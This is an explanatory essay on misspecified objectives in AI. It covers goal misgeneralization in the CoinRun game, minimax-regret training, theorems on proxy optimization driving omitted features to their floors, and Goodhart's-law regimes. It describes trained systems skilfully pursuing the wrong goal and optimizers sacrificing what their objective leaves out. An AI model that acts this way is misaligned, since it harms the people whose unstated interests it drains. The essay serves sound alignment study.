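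A more practical reply is to add assumptions about how people err, commonly that errors are random and less likely when the consequences are worse. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If someone misses her train every Monday because she underestimates the walk to the station, a learner that assumes random errors would conclude that she wants to miss it. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming rationality can leave a learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. It also finds that a learner with a correct model of someone's irrationality can learn more about what she wants than it could from rational behaviour, because her mistakes depend on her reward function. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, since the benefit requires the correct model.

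Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such attempt as promising. It starts with a flexible planner that behaves much like a rational person who makes random errors, then adjusts it to fit a person whose errors are systematic. This starting point is still an assumption, but a weaker one than insisting that people are rational.

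People judge every day what others want and where others have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. That seems right, and it makes the result less bleak than it first appears, because a designer could build some of those assumptions into a machine. The traveller could also tell the program that she misread the advertisement. But the program can use this only if it assumes that people's reports of their own mistakes are mostly true, and her bookings alone could not establish that.

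### Equal scores, different models

The same ambiguity arises when a neural network learns from examples, except that many models, rather than many reward functions, can fit the same examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) reported that models trained from different random seeds had equal test scores but behaved differently under new conditions. A random seed is the number that determines the arbitrary choices in training, such as the network's initial weights.

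The usual test does not catch this because it uses the same kind of examples as the training. If every quiet room in both sets is at the back of the building, a model that responds to quiet and one that responds to the room's position can get identical scores. Their answers differ only when somebody tests them on a quiet room at the front.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration for systems that act uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the experiment reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021), reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and nothing else earned any reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so the rewards fit "reach the coin" and "go to the end" equally well.

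The researchers then placed the coin at random in new levels. The trained system often navigated competently to the end but missed the coin. Langosco and colleagues named this failure goal misgeneralization. It differs from ordinary incompetence because the system's skills carried over to the new levels. The term describes behaviour that looks like skilled pursuit of the wrong goal, and the system could behave this way without any inner representation of "the end of the level".

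CoinRun's reward function correctly rewarded collecting coins and nothing else, but during training both candidate goals earned the same reward. CoinRun differs from the vague requests discussed earlier because its designers had specified what they wanted, but the training levels still did not distinguish that goal from the other candidate.

A little variety in the coin's position during training was enough to correct the behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) notes that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels prevented the failure in the original experiment. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins evenly over the last fifth of the level, and the trained system then collected coins anywhere. Those coins were all still near the right-hand end, so the training levels only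 had to separate the coin from the wall, without closely resembling the test levels.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, reports correct behaviour without new reward information. It compared an ordinary system, trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with one that used an algorithm called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). The ACE system went on learning in levels of the test kind, but never found out which actions earned a reward there. From those levels it could learn that coins and walls are sometimes in different places, but not which of the two had earned the reward before. Whatever made the system favour the coin must have come from the algorithm or the earlier training.

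### Training on the worst case

Adding levels where the coin is away from the wall is easy once somebody has noticed that the two always appear together. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted a method that works without anyone identifying the wrong goal in advance. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one.

Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, which is risky when few of them distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. In practice, training stops near the best score, so if it accepts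 any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can accept this one. The shortfall may be large if the system later faces mostly distinguishing levels. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

Their alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible result in a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

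where $V$ is the expected total reward. An adversary, in practice another part of the training program, picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the system trains on those. If the policy heads for the wall and ignores the coin, its regret is highest where the two are far apart, so such levels soon dominate the training.

This works because a policy that can see which level it is in could play each one perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy trained to within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any later mix of those levels, however many are distinguishing.

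Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple maze games with a simulated mouse. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so both "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" fit most training levels. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense, while the test levels had ten keys and three chests. The team varied the share of training levels where the two goals led to different behavior, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested the mouse only on levels of that kind.

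Standard training went wrong in the corner and key games until about 10% of the training levels distinguished between the possible goals. In the dish game, 1% was enough. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these figures suggest that no single amount of variety is safe for every task.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. The simpler adversary stored high-regret levels and replayed them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also edited those levels to make similar ones. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for each level, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

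In most real tasks nobody knows the best possible score, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest score the system had ever reached in a level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training in the key game. The system seldom reached a high score by chance when a level had only three chests, so the estimate was too low. This made the regret look small, and the adversary did not select the levels that mattered.

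These methods also require that the adversary be able to find or create distinguishing levels. They failed when the original mix contained none and editing could not produce any. ACCEL could succeed without any in the original mix when the researchers allowed edits that separated the cheese from the corner. No method of this kind would work in a training simulator where the cheese could never leave the corner.

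The method needs a reward function that is correct in rare levels as well as common ones. This is easy in the mazes, because the simulator can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. A designer who has left something out of the reward function has no such check, and the adversary would look for levels where the system falls short on the reward as written. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as underspecified in rare situations and encourage behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty.

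## What does an optimizer do with the features its objective leaves out?

The traveller's request left out nine features she cared about, so a random pick from the rooms that meet it would suit her about once in 512 tries. Suppose she instead tells the program to find the lowest price. Locks, thick windows and clean sheets cost money, so a hotel without them can charge less, and the program will pick it. Her chance of an acceptable room may now be far worse than one in 512, because searching for a low price favours rooms without the features she forgot.

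In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared the result to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. This was an informal remark, and the word "often" leaves open when it holds.

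### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model in which a version of Russell's remark can be proved. A state of the world is a list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each feature that a person cares about. They assume the following:

- Each feature has a floor $b_i$, a value below which it cannot go.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ is continuous and rises strictly with every feature.
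- True utility $U(s)$ is continuous and also rises strictly with every feature, so more of anything is better.
- The proxy $M(s)$ is continuous and rises strictly with each feature it counts, but it counts only some of them.

An optimizer starts in one feasible state and moves through others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it eventually raises the proxy to the highest value any feasible state allows, or arbitrarily close to it. They assume almost nothing about its method or route.

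The paper's example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four features' values. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these values can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest when each feature has a value of 5, for a total of 20.

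Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. If the proxy is the sum of those two and no feature can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for diversity or well-being, a total of 14.1. That is a loss only if the site started with a higher total. A site that began with 2 for revenue, 2 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 6 for well-being had a total of 17, so it would lose nearly 3. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration, which also began with high diversity and well-being, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting value whichever two features the proxy included.

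### Why omitted features end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer settles on a final state $s^*$, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value in that state. They assume that some omitted feature $k$ is above its lowest value at $s^*$ and derive a contradiction.

1. Lower feature $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, keeping it above its floor. The cost rises strictly with every feature, so it now falls, which frees some resources.
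2. Use those resources to raise some feature $j$ that the proxy counts, by a small amount $\delta$. The cost is continuous, so if $\delta$ is small enough the new state is still feasible.
3. The proxy does not depend on feature $k$, and it rises with feature $j$. The new state therefore has a higher proxy value than $s^*$.
4. But the optimizer has already pushed the proxy to its highest feasible value, so no feasible state can have a higher one. Feature $k$ must have been at its floor after all.

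The same steps work for every omitted feature $k$, even if the optimizer doesn't know that $k$ exists or that anyone cares about it. Any resources that support $k$ could go towards something the proxy measures instead, and a thorough enough search will find a way to move them.

The proof does not use true utility, so the theorem alone cannot show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it might even be the best one.

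### A worked example

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks under what conditions maximizing a proxy does harm. Neth uses a world with just two features, $x$ and $y$, which might be happiness and beauty. The feasible states satisfy

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0, \quad y \ge 0.$$

True utility is $x + y$. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone.

The best state maximizes $x + y$, which equals $\log_2(2^x \cdot 2^y)$. Two positive numbers that add up to 20 have the largest product when each is 10, so the best state has $x = y = \log_2 10$, or about 3.32. Its true utility is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.64.

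An optimizer that maximizes $x$ ends with $y = 0$, as the theorem requires. Since $2^0 = 1$, that leaves $2^x = 19$, so $x$ is about 4.25 and so is true utility. Suppose it starts at $(3,3)$ and lowers $y$ only when it needs the resources:

| Step | $x$ | $y$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Raise $x$ without touching $y$ | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut $y$ to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cut $y$ to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
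| Cut $y$ to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The optimizer does some good at first, because the starting state leaves resources unused. Once those are used up, it has to take resources from $y$. The proxy still rises at every step, but each unit taken from $y$ adds less to $x$ than the one before. Cutting $y$ from 3 to 2 raises $x$ by 0.42, while cutting it from 1 to 0 raises $x$ by only 0.08.

Starting from $(2,2)$, where true utility is 4, the same optimizer leaves the person who set the proxy slightly better off. It can raise $x$ to 4 without changing $y$, which brings true utility to 6, but true utility then falls to 4.25.

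Lowering the floor on $y$ makes the outcome much worse. If $y$ can fall to $-5$, the optimizer lowers it by five more units to gain an extra 0.07 of $x$, which rises to $\log_2(20 - 2^{-5})$, or about 4.32. True utility is then about $-0.68$.

### How large can the loss be?

A second theorem from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which losses can be as large as anyone cares to name. They call optimization $u$-costly if true utility ends at $u$ or below as the proxy approaches its highest value. If the proxy only keeps returning towards that value without staying near it, true utility has to keep returning to about $u$ or below. The theorem says that these two statements are equivalent:

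- For every number $u$, the set $\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u \,\}$ is compact.
- For every $u$, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one feature, and every omitted feature $k$, there is a number $B$ such that optimization is $u$-costly whenever the floor $b_k$ is below $B$.

A set of this kind is compact if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. The condition does not depend on the floors. It means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than $u$.

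Neth's example meets this condition. The resource limit keeps both $x$ and $y$ below 4.33, so if their sum is at least $u$, neither can be lower than $u - 4.33$. The same limit means that a floor of $-105$ on $y$ is low enough to make true utility end below $-100$.

The proof that compactness leads to large losses is similar to the earlier one. The feasible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. If the floor is low enough, lowering an omitted feature in that state and raising a counted one gives an even higher proxy value. The highest proxy values therefore lie outside the set, and an optimizer that gets close enough to them must end up in states worth less than $u$.

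The order of the conditions matters because $B$ can depend on $u$. In any one world the floors are fixed, so true utility can't fall below its value when every feature is at its floor. "Arbitrarily large losses" means that for any given loss, a low enough floor would produce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's introduction describes the person as ending up arbitrarily worse off, which could easily suggest an unlimited fall in a single world.

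Their content-ranking example does not show unlimited losses either. Its limit applies to squared scores, so a diversity score of $-3$ would use up as much of the limit as a score of 3. Lowering the floor below zero would change nothing, because the system would still stop at zero diversity and zero well-being, with a total of 14.1. The example shows how a good starting state can get worse, but larger losses require a cost function like Neth's, which keeps falling as a feature falls.

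Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. The extra utility per unit of resources must never rise as a feature grows, and must eventually shrink towards zero. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, and each extra unit of a feature must use at least some fixed positive amount of resources. These conditions are not necessary. Neth's example is compact even though it breaks the last one, since an extra unit of $y$ uses almost no resources when $y$ is very negative.

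### When is the final state worse?

Neth argues that compactness is a poor test of whether a proxy will do harm, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition because it can hold when the proxy does no harm. The two-feature world is compact whatever the starting state, but an optimizer that starts from $(2,2)$ leaves the person better off because the floor on $y$ prevents a loss. This objection does not apply to the theorem itself, which also requires a low floor. The published paper lists the low floor as a second key criterion, although its supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), names only compactness. Neth argues that if nobody knows how low the floors are, compactness alone gives no reason to expect a loss.

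The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower bound. Suppose no state is worth less than some number $u$. Then every state that meets the resource limit is worth at least $u$, and the set in the theorem contains all of them. That set is unbounded, and therefore not compact, because any feature can fall without limit when we ignore the floors.

But a proxy can obviously do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces the utility $x + y$ with

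$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in exactly the same order. An optimizer that starts at $(3,3)$ and maximizes $x$ takes the same path as before and ends in the same state. True utility falls from 0.998 to 0.986, and the person still prefers the state she started in. Compactness fails only because the numbers have changed.

A theorem about arbitrarily large losses has to exclude utilities with a lower bound. But most people who adopt a proxy want to know whether it will leave them worse off, which doesn't depend on whether losses could be unlimited.

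Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. The weaker is Minimal Balance, which holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Under the first theorem, every omitted feature is at its floor in the optimizer's final state, so that state cannot be one of the best if Minimal Balance holds. The person may still be better off than when she started.

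Actual Balance compares the final state with the starting one. It requires some omitted feature $k$ to be above its floor in the starting state $s^{(0)}$, and

$$U(s^{(0)}) > U(s) \quad \text{for every feasible } s \text{ with } s_k = b_k.$$

Under Actual Balance, any state with feature $k$ at its floor is worse than the starting state. The optimizer's final state has feature $k$ at its floor, so it is worse than the starting state. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because the best state is at least as good as the starting state and so cannot have feature $k$ at its floor.

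In the two-feature world, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has $y = 3.32$. No feasible state with $y = 0$ is worth more than 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds from $(3,3)$, which is worth 6, but fails from $(2,2)$, which is worth 4.

Minimal Balance can fail as well. Suppose the resource limit is $x + y \le 5$ with both floors at zero, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. A unit of resources adds twice as much utility when spent on $y$ as on $x$, so the best state has $x = 0$ and $y = 5$. The optimizer reaches this same state by driving the omitted feature $x$ to its floor, so the person gets the outcome they would have wanted.

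These conditions also require less detail about utility than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank. Neither changes when we replace $x + y$ with the bounded version.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, though. It requires any state with an omitted feature at its minimum to be worse than the present, and the theorem adds only that the optimizer will reach such a state. So the case against proxies depends mostly on whether the condition is true. Neth defends it with the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Publishing more papers might be worth a slight loss of significance, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all. He also compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed pot of money. A proxy is like a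 deal that only some of them negotiated, whereas a fair deal would be unlikely to leave all the others with nothing.

Neth's examples are plausible, but they do not show how often the condition holds. The condition becomes easier to meet as a proxy omits more features, because only one of them needs to be indispensable. For the traveller, that feature might be a bedroom door that locks. If she already has a decent room and no discount would persuade her to take one without a lock, Actual Balance holds, whatever she thinks about the colour of the walls.

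When there is one final state $s^*$, Neth measures the loss from using a proxy in two ways. The ideal loss is the highest feasible true utility minus $U(s^*)$, and the actual loss is $U(s^{(0)}) - U(s^*)$. In the two-feature world, the ideal loss is always 2.40. The actual loss is 1.75 from $(3,3)$ and $-0.25$, a small gain, from $(2,2)$. The ideal loss is the most utility it would be worth giving up to find and maximize true utility instead of $x$.

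### What if the features do not compete?

The proof depends on step 1, in which lowering an omitted feature frees resources for something else. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the result relies heavily on the assumptions of strict increase and that a casual reader could miss this. In plain terms, the reviewer wrote, the first theorem means that if moving in one direction always makes more utility available in the others, an optimizer will move as far as it can in that direction.

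Suppose $x$ and $y$ do not compete, so each can be anything from 0 to 4 regardless of the other. An optimizer that starts from $(3,3)$ can raise $x$ to 4 and leave $y$ alone, which raises true utility from 6 to 7. Lowering $y$ would not allow a higher $x$, so maximizing the proxy gives no reason to do it.

Whether features compete can depend on what the optimizer is able to change. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story in which managers judged Soviet factories by the number of nails they made. The value of the nails also depends on their size and strength. If a factory chooses how many machines to order, the number of nails is a good proxy, because extra machines make more nails without changing their size. But if it chooses the shape of the mould, it can make more nails by making them smaller, until they are useless.

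*Constructing Goodhart* also argues that a proxy usually does no harm from a random starting point. A random mould is as likely to be too large as too small. If it is too large, the factory makes giant, useless nails, and a smaller mould improves both their number and their size. But real factories don't start from random moulds, because people usually agree quickly to a change that improves one thing and makes nothing else worse. Over time, these changes leave a factory on the Pareto frontier, where it cannot improve one thing without making another worse.

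Maximizing a proxy from the frontier must make at least one other objective worse. *Constructing Goodhart* goes too far in concluding that it must harm all of them. The total across all objectives may also improve for a while, for example if the factory has been making too few nails out of perfectionism.

A commenter on the post points out that a proxy needs some room below the frontier to look good. In Neth's example, raising $x$ from 3 to 3.58 raises true utility by the same amount. Someone who had seen only that range would conclude that $x$ was an excellent measure, and could not tell from those figures that it would stop being one once the unused resources ran out.

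Competition also requires the optimizer to control the features. Another NeurIPS reviewer rejected the model because it seemed to assume an AI system that could do almost anything, whereas engineers design real systems for limited tasks and test them. This objection is stronger for some systems than for others. A program that only sorts hotels cannot remove a lock from a door, but it can pick a hotel without locks. If millions of travellers use it, hotels have a reason to save money on locks. Neth adds that other causes can keep an omitted feature from reaching its floor, but he thinks relying on this would be unwise.

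The proof also assumes that trades can be of any size, but real features can often only be added or removed whole. Suppose the traveller's proxy is the number of beds, and removing the lock from a door saves £30. If another bed costs £200, the saving is too small to buy one, so the optimizer may leave the lock in place. If the proxy is the price in pence, almost any saving improves it. An optimizer is therefore more likely to sacrifice omitted features when its proxy is a fine-grained measure such as money than when it is a coarse one.

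The theorem covers only proxies that leave features out. Neth notes that a proxy could instead include every feature but weight them wrongly, which would make it misspecified without being underspecified. Wrong weights can do much less damage than omissions. Suppose true utility in the two-feature world is $x + 2y$, so the best state is worth about 10.21. An optimizer that maximizes $x + y$ still chooses $x = y = 3.32$, which is worth 9.97. One that maximizes $x$ alone still ends at $(4.25, 0)$, which is worth 4.25. Weighting $y$ wrongly loses 0.24 of the achievable utility, compared with 5.96 for omitting it. In this case at least, a rough guess at the importance of $y$ is far better than leaving it out.

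### What if the optimizer picks at random?

When features do not compete, many states can share the highest proxy value, and the outcome depends on how the optimizer chooses among them. In the world where $x$ and $y$ can each be anything from 0 to 4, every state with $x = 4$ has the highest proxy value. If the optimizer picks one of these states at random, with every value of $y$ equally likely, $y$ averages 2 and true utility averages 6. The starting state $(3,3)$ already has a true utility of 6, and the optimizer would have reached 7 by raising $x$ to 4 and leaving $y$ at 3.

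The average outcome gets worse as the number of omitted features grows. If there were ten features like $y$, all starting at 3 and all free to vary, picking at random would lower each by an average of 1, so the person would lose an average of 10 in total in return for a gain of 1 on $x$. Random choice does harm here because the omitted features started above their average. If they had all started at 1, random choice would have improved them on average.

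Russell's "extreme values" are therefore not inevitable when solutions tie on the objective. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, links his remark to the fundamental theorem of linear programming. Under that theorem, if a problem with a linear objective and linear limits has a best solution and its feasible region has corners, at least one best solution lies at a corner. A method that searches only the corners will push omitted features to extremes even when this doesn't improve the objective. In the world just described, it would set $y$ to 0 or 4, while other methods could stop anywhere in between.

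Random choice also matters in a world with competition if the goal is a condition instead of a score. Suppose the goal in Neth's example is $x \ge 3$. The state $(3,3)$ meets it, so an optimizer that stops as soon as it succeeds will do nothing. If it instead picks uniformly at random from the feasible states with $x \ge 3$, true utility averages about 5, which is worse than the 6 it started with but better than the 4.25 from maximizing $x$.

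### What if only the short run matters?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two negative theorems describe where an optimizer ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Neth thinks it would be foolish to assume that a proxy will fail only after we are dead. Results about the short run require further assumptions about how the optimizer moves.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two. They assume that utility has non-increasing returns and that costs do not grow more slowly as features increase, which in mathematical terms means that $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex, both with smooth curves. They also assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it never lowers an omitted feature unless the proxy benefits. They then define the sensitivity of a feature as the extra utility it gives per unit of resources,

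$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

Any small improvement in the proxy also improves true utility if the proxy counts the features with the highest sensitivities and values them as true utility does with the omitted features held at their starting levels. The theorem guarantees this only within some unspecified distance of the starting state.

In Neth's example, the sensitivity of $x$ is $1/(2^x \ln 2)$, and $y$ has the same formula. At $(2,4)$, where there are no unused resources and true utility is 6, this gives 0.36 for $x$ and 0.09 for $y$. Giving up a little $y$ therefore yields four times as much $x$. An efficient optimizer that maximizes $x$ first raises true utility, which peaks at 6.64 when the two features are equal, falls back to 6 at $(4,2)$ and ends at 4.25. If the proxy had been $y$, true utility would have started falling at once. Either proxy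 ends with one feature at zero and the other at 4.25, so the long-run true utility is the same.

If an optimizer is inefficient, the person is not guaranteed to benefit even in the short run. A wasteful optimizer could raise the proxy by increasing $x$ a tiny amount while cutting $y$ by a huge one, even though it didn't need the resources. The explosion in the story of the outcome pump was wasteful in this sense if firefighters could have carried the mother just as far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that against the worst possible optimizer, the best a person can guarantee herself is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. A rising proxy does not rule out such destruction, though the proof does not imply that real optimizers are likely to cause it.

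Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the short-run theorem to argue for changing the proxy as the world changes. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that finding the most sensitive features would require knowing the true utility function, and anyone who knew that could simply give it to the optimizer.

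## When does harder optimization of an incomplete objective stop helping?

In the resource models above, an optimizer does harm by draining the features its proxy leaves out. A proxy can also mislead an optimizer that changes nothing and only picks from a list. Suppose the traveller's program books the hotel with the highest review score. Let $M$ be the score, $G$ how good the hotel would really be for her, and $\xi$ the error, which includes the effect of everything the reviewers left out. Then

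$$M = G + \xi.$$

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the relation this way. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes it as $U = X + V$, where $U$ is the proxy, $X$ the error and $V$ the true value.

The simplest case is the regressional effect described earlier, where the goal $G$ and the error $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. A hotel that scores 4 is then worth only 2 on average, because the goal and the error contribute equally to the score on average. The average hotel is worth 0, so choosing by score still helps the traveller. If $G$ and $\xi$ each have a standard deviation of 1, a hotel that scores 4 has only about one chance in 430 of being worse than average.

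A longer list gets her a better hotel on average, but she is more disappointed because it falls further short of its score. The highest-scoring of 100 hotels scores about 3.5 on average and is worth about 1.8. The highest-scoring of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online article by Yudkowsky, credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest score is still the best strategy in a case like this.

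*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) writes $G = M + \xi$ at one point, although its results use the first form. The difference matters to anyone who assumes independence. If reviewers rated location perfectly and ignored noise levels, and noise levels were unrelated to location, a hotel that scored 4 would be worth 4 on average. The halving comes from errors in the score, not from features that vary independently of it.

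### When extreme scores are mostly error

Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value more than 10 standard deviations above the mean is less than one in $10^{23}$. In distributions with heavier tails, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly as the value grows. Suppose the goal is still normal, but the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ of at least 1. The chance of an error above 10 is then one in 1,000, so a hotel that scores above 10 almost certainly scored that high because of error, perhaps from a batch of fake reviews.

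| Hotels scoring above | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, as the cut-off gets stricter, the traveller eventually does no better than picking a hotel at random. Kwa and colleagues prove this for any independent error whose tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's. They call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", though in this model the final outcome is no worse than not optimizing.

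Whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail matters more than how heavy either tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if both have power-law tails (such as $1/x^3$) and the error's is thinner, the proxy becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal among the highest scores.

### Useless, harmful and benign selection

El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by score and measure the correlation between the score $M$ and the true value $G$ within that group. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation approaches zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. They call it infinite if the average true value of the chosen options falls without limit.

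In their weak example, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution. If the error averages 0.1, the average true value of options that score above the cut-off rises to about 0.90 and stays there for every cut-off above 1. It levels off because a further increase in error of a given size is equally likely, however large the error already is, so raising the cut-off further removes the same proportion of good and bad options.

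The same goal becomes a strong case when the error follows a power law. With the $1/x^3$ tail, an error known to be at least $x$ averages $1.5x$. To score above 11, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 10, so those that pass average $1 + 15 = 16$. A worthless option needs an error of at least 11, so those that pass average 16.5. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher. As selection gets stricter, the average true value first rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average for a random pick.

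In this example, harm can start early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that if the overall correlation between $M$ and $G$ is 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend heavily on the distributions, though. In one of their calculations, where the goal also had a power-law tail, harm began only at around the top one in four million.

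Majka and El-Mhamdi redefine the regimes by what eventually happens to the goal:

| Regime | As the cut-off rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | Power-law goal, error with a thinner tail |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
| Weak | The average true value stays below some level short of the maximum | Evenly spread goal, exponential error |
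| Strong | The average true value approaches its minimum | Exponential goal, with the largest errors on the worst options |

The two papers therefore define "strong" and "weak" differently. The evenly spread goal with a power-law error is strong by the 2024 definition, because the correlation turns negative, but only weak by the 2025 definition, because the average true value settles at 0.5 rather than 0. The 2025 definitions seem more useful for deciding whether to keep optimizing, since results can be excellent even when the correlation among the top scorers is near zero.

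### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is unlikely when the error comes from omitted features. In Neth's two-feature world, the goal is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$, so the error is $-y$. Lowering $y$ therefore reduces the goal's value and increases the error.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. If $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, then for a high cut-off $m$ the average true value of the chosen options is about

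$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With equal variances this is $m/2$ whatever the covariance, so the worked example still holds. More generally, $a+c$ is the covariance between the proxy and the goal. If the two are jointly normal, a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal in ordinary data therefore keeps helping no matter how strong the selection is.

Outside that setting, choosing by estimated value can do harm even when the errors have thin tails. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options, where the errors in the estimates are normally distributed and average zero. Five options are worth 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth $-20$, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. One of the bad options has the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so choosing the highest estimate yields about $-17$ on average, while choosing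 at random yields $-5$.

Kwa and colleagues describe a similar case in which the score is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones, those worth between $-1$ and 1. Nearly all the highest scores belong to these mediocre options. The paper gives their limiting average value as 0, but it should be 1, because an option worth 1 needs a slightly smaller error in its favor than the other mediocre options do to reach the same score. With either value, harder selection soon stops finding options that are better than mediocre.

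In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example, the goal has an exponential distribution with an average of 1. In the simplest version, an option worth $G$ has an error of 1 plus a random amount that averages $1/G$, which is 0.5 for an option worth 2 and 100 for one worth 0.01. Options that score above a high cut-off $m$ are worth only about $1/m$ on average.

Replacing each error with its square root thins the tail, but the average true value of options scoring above $m$ then falls faster, to about $1/m^2$. Majka and El-Mhamdi take this as a sign that thinner tails can be worse. But this compares the two versions at the same score. Taking square roots does not change which options have the largest errors, so selecting the top one in a million gives options worth about a millionth on average in both versions.

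El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user comes to prefer whatever the algorithm has already shown. The designers' measure underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version that the measure ranked highest had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice. The example does show how a system that changes its users can produce errors that no test on old data would reveal.

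### Overoptimizing a reward model

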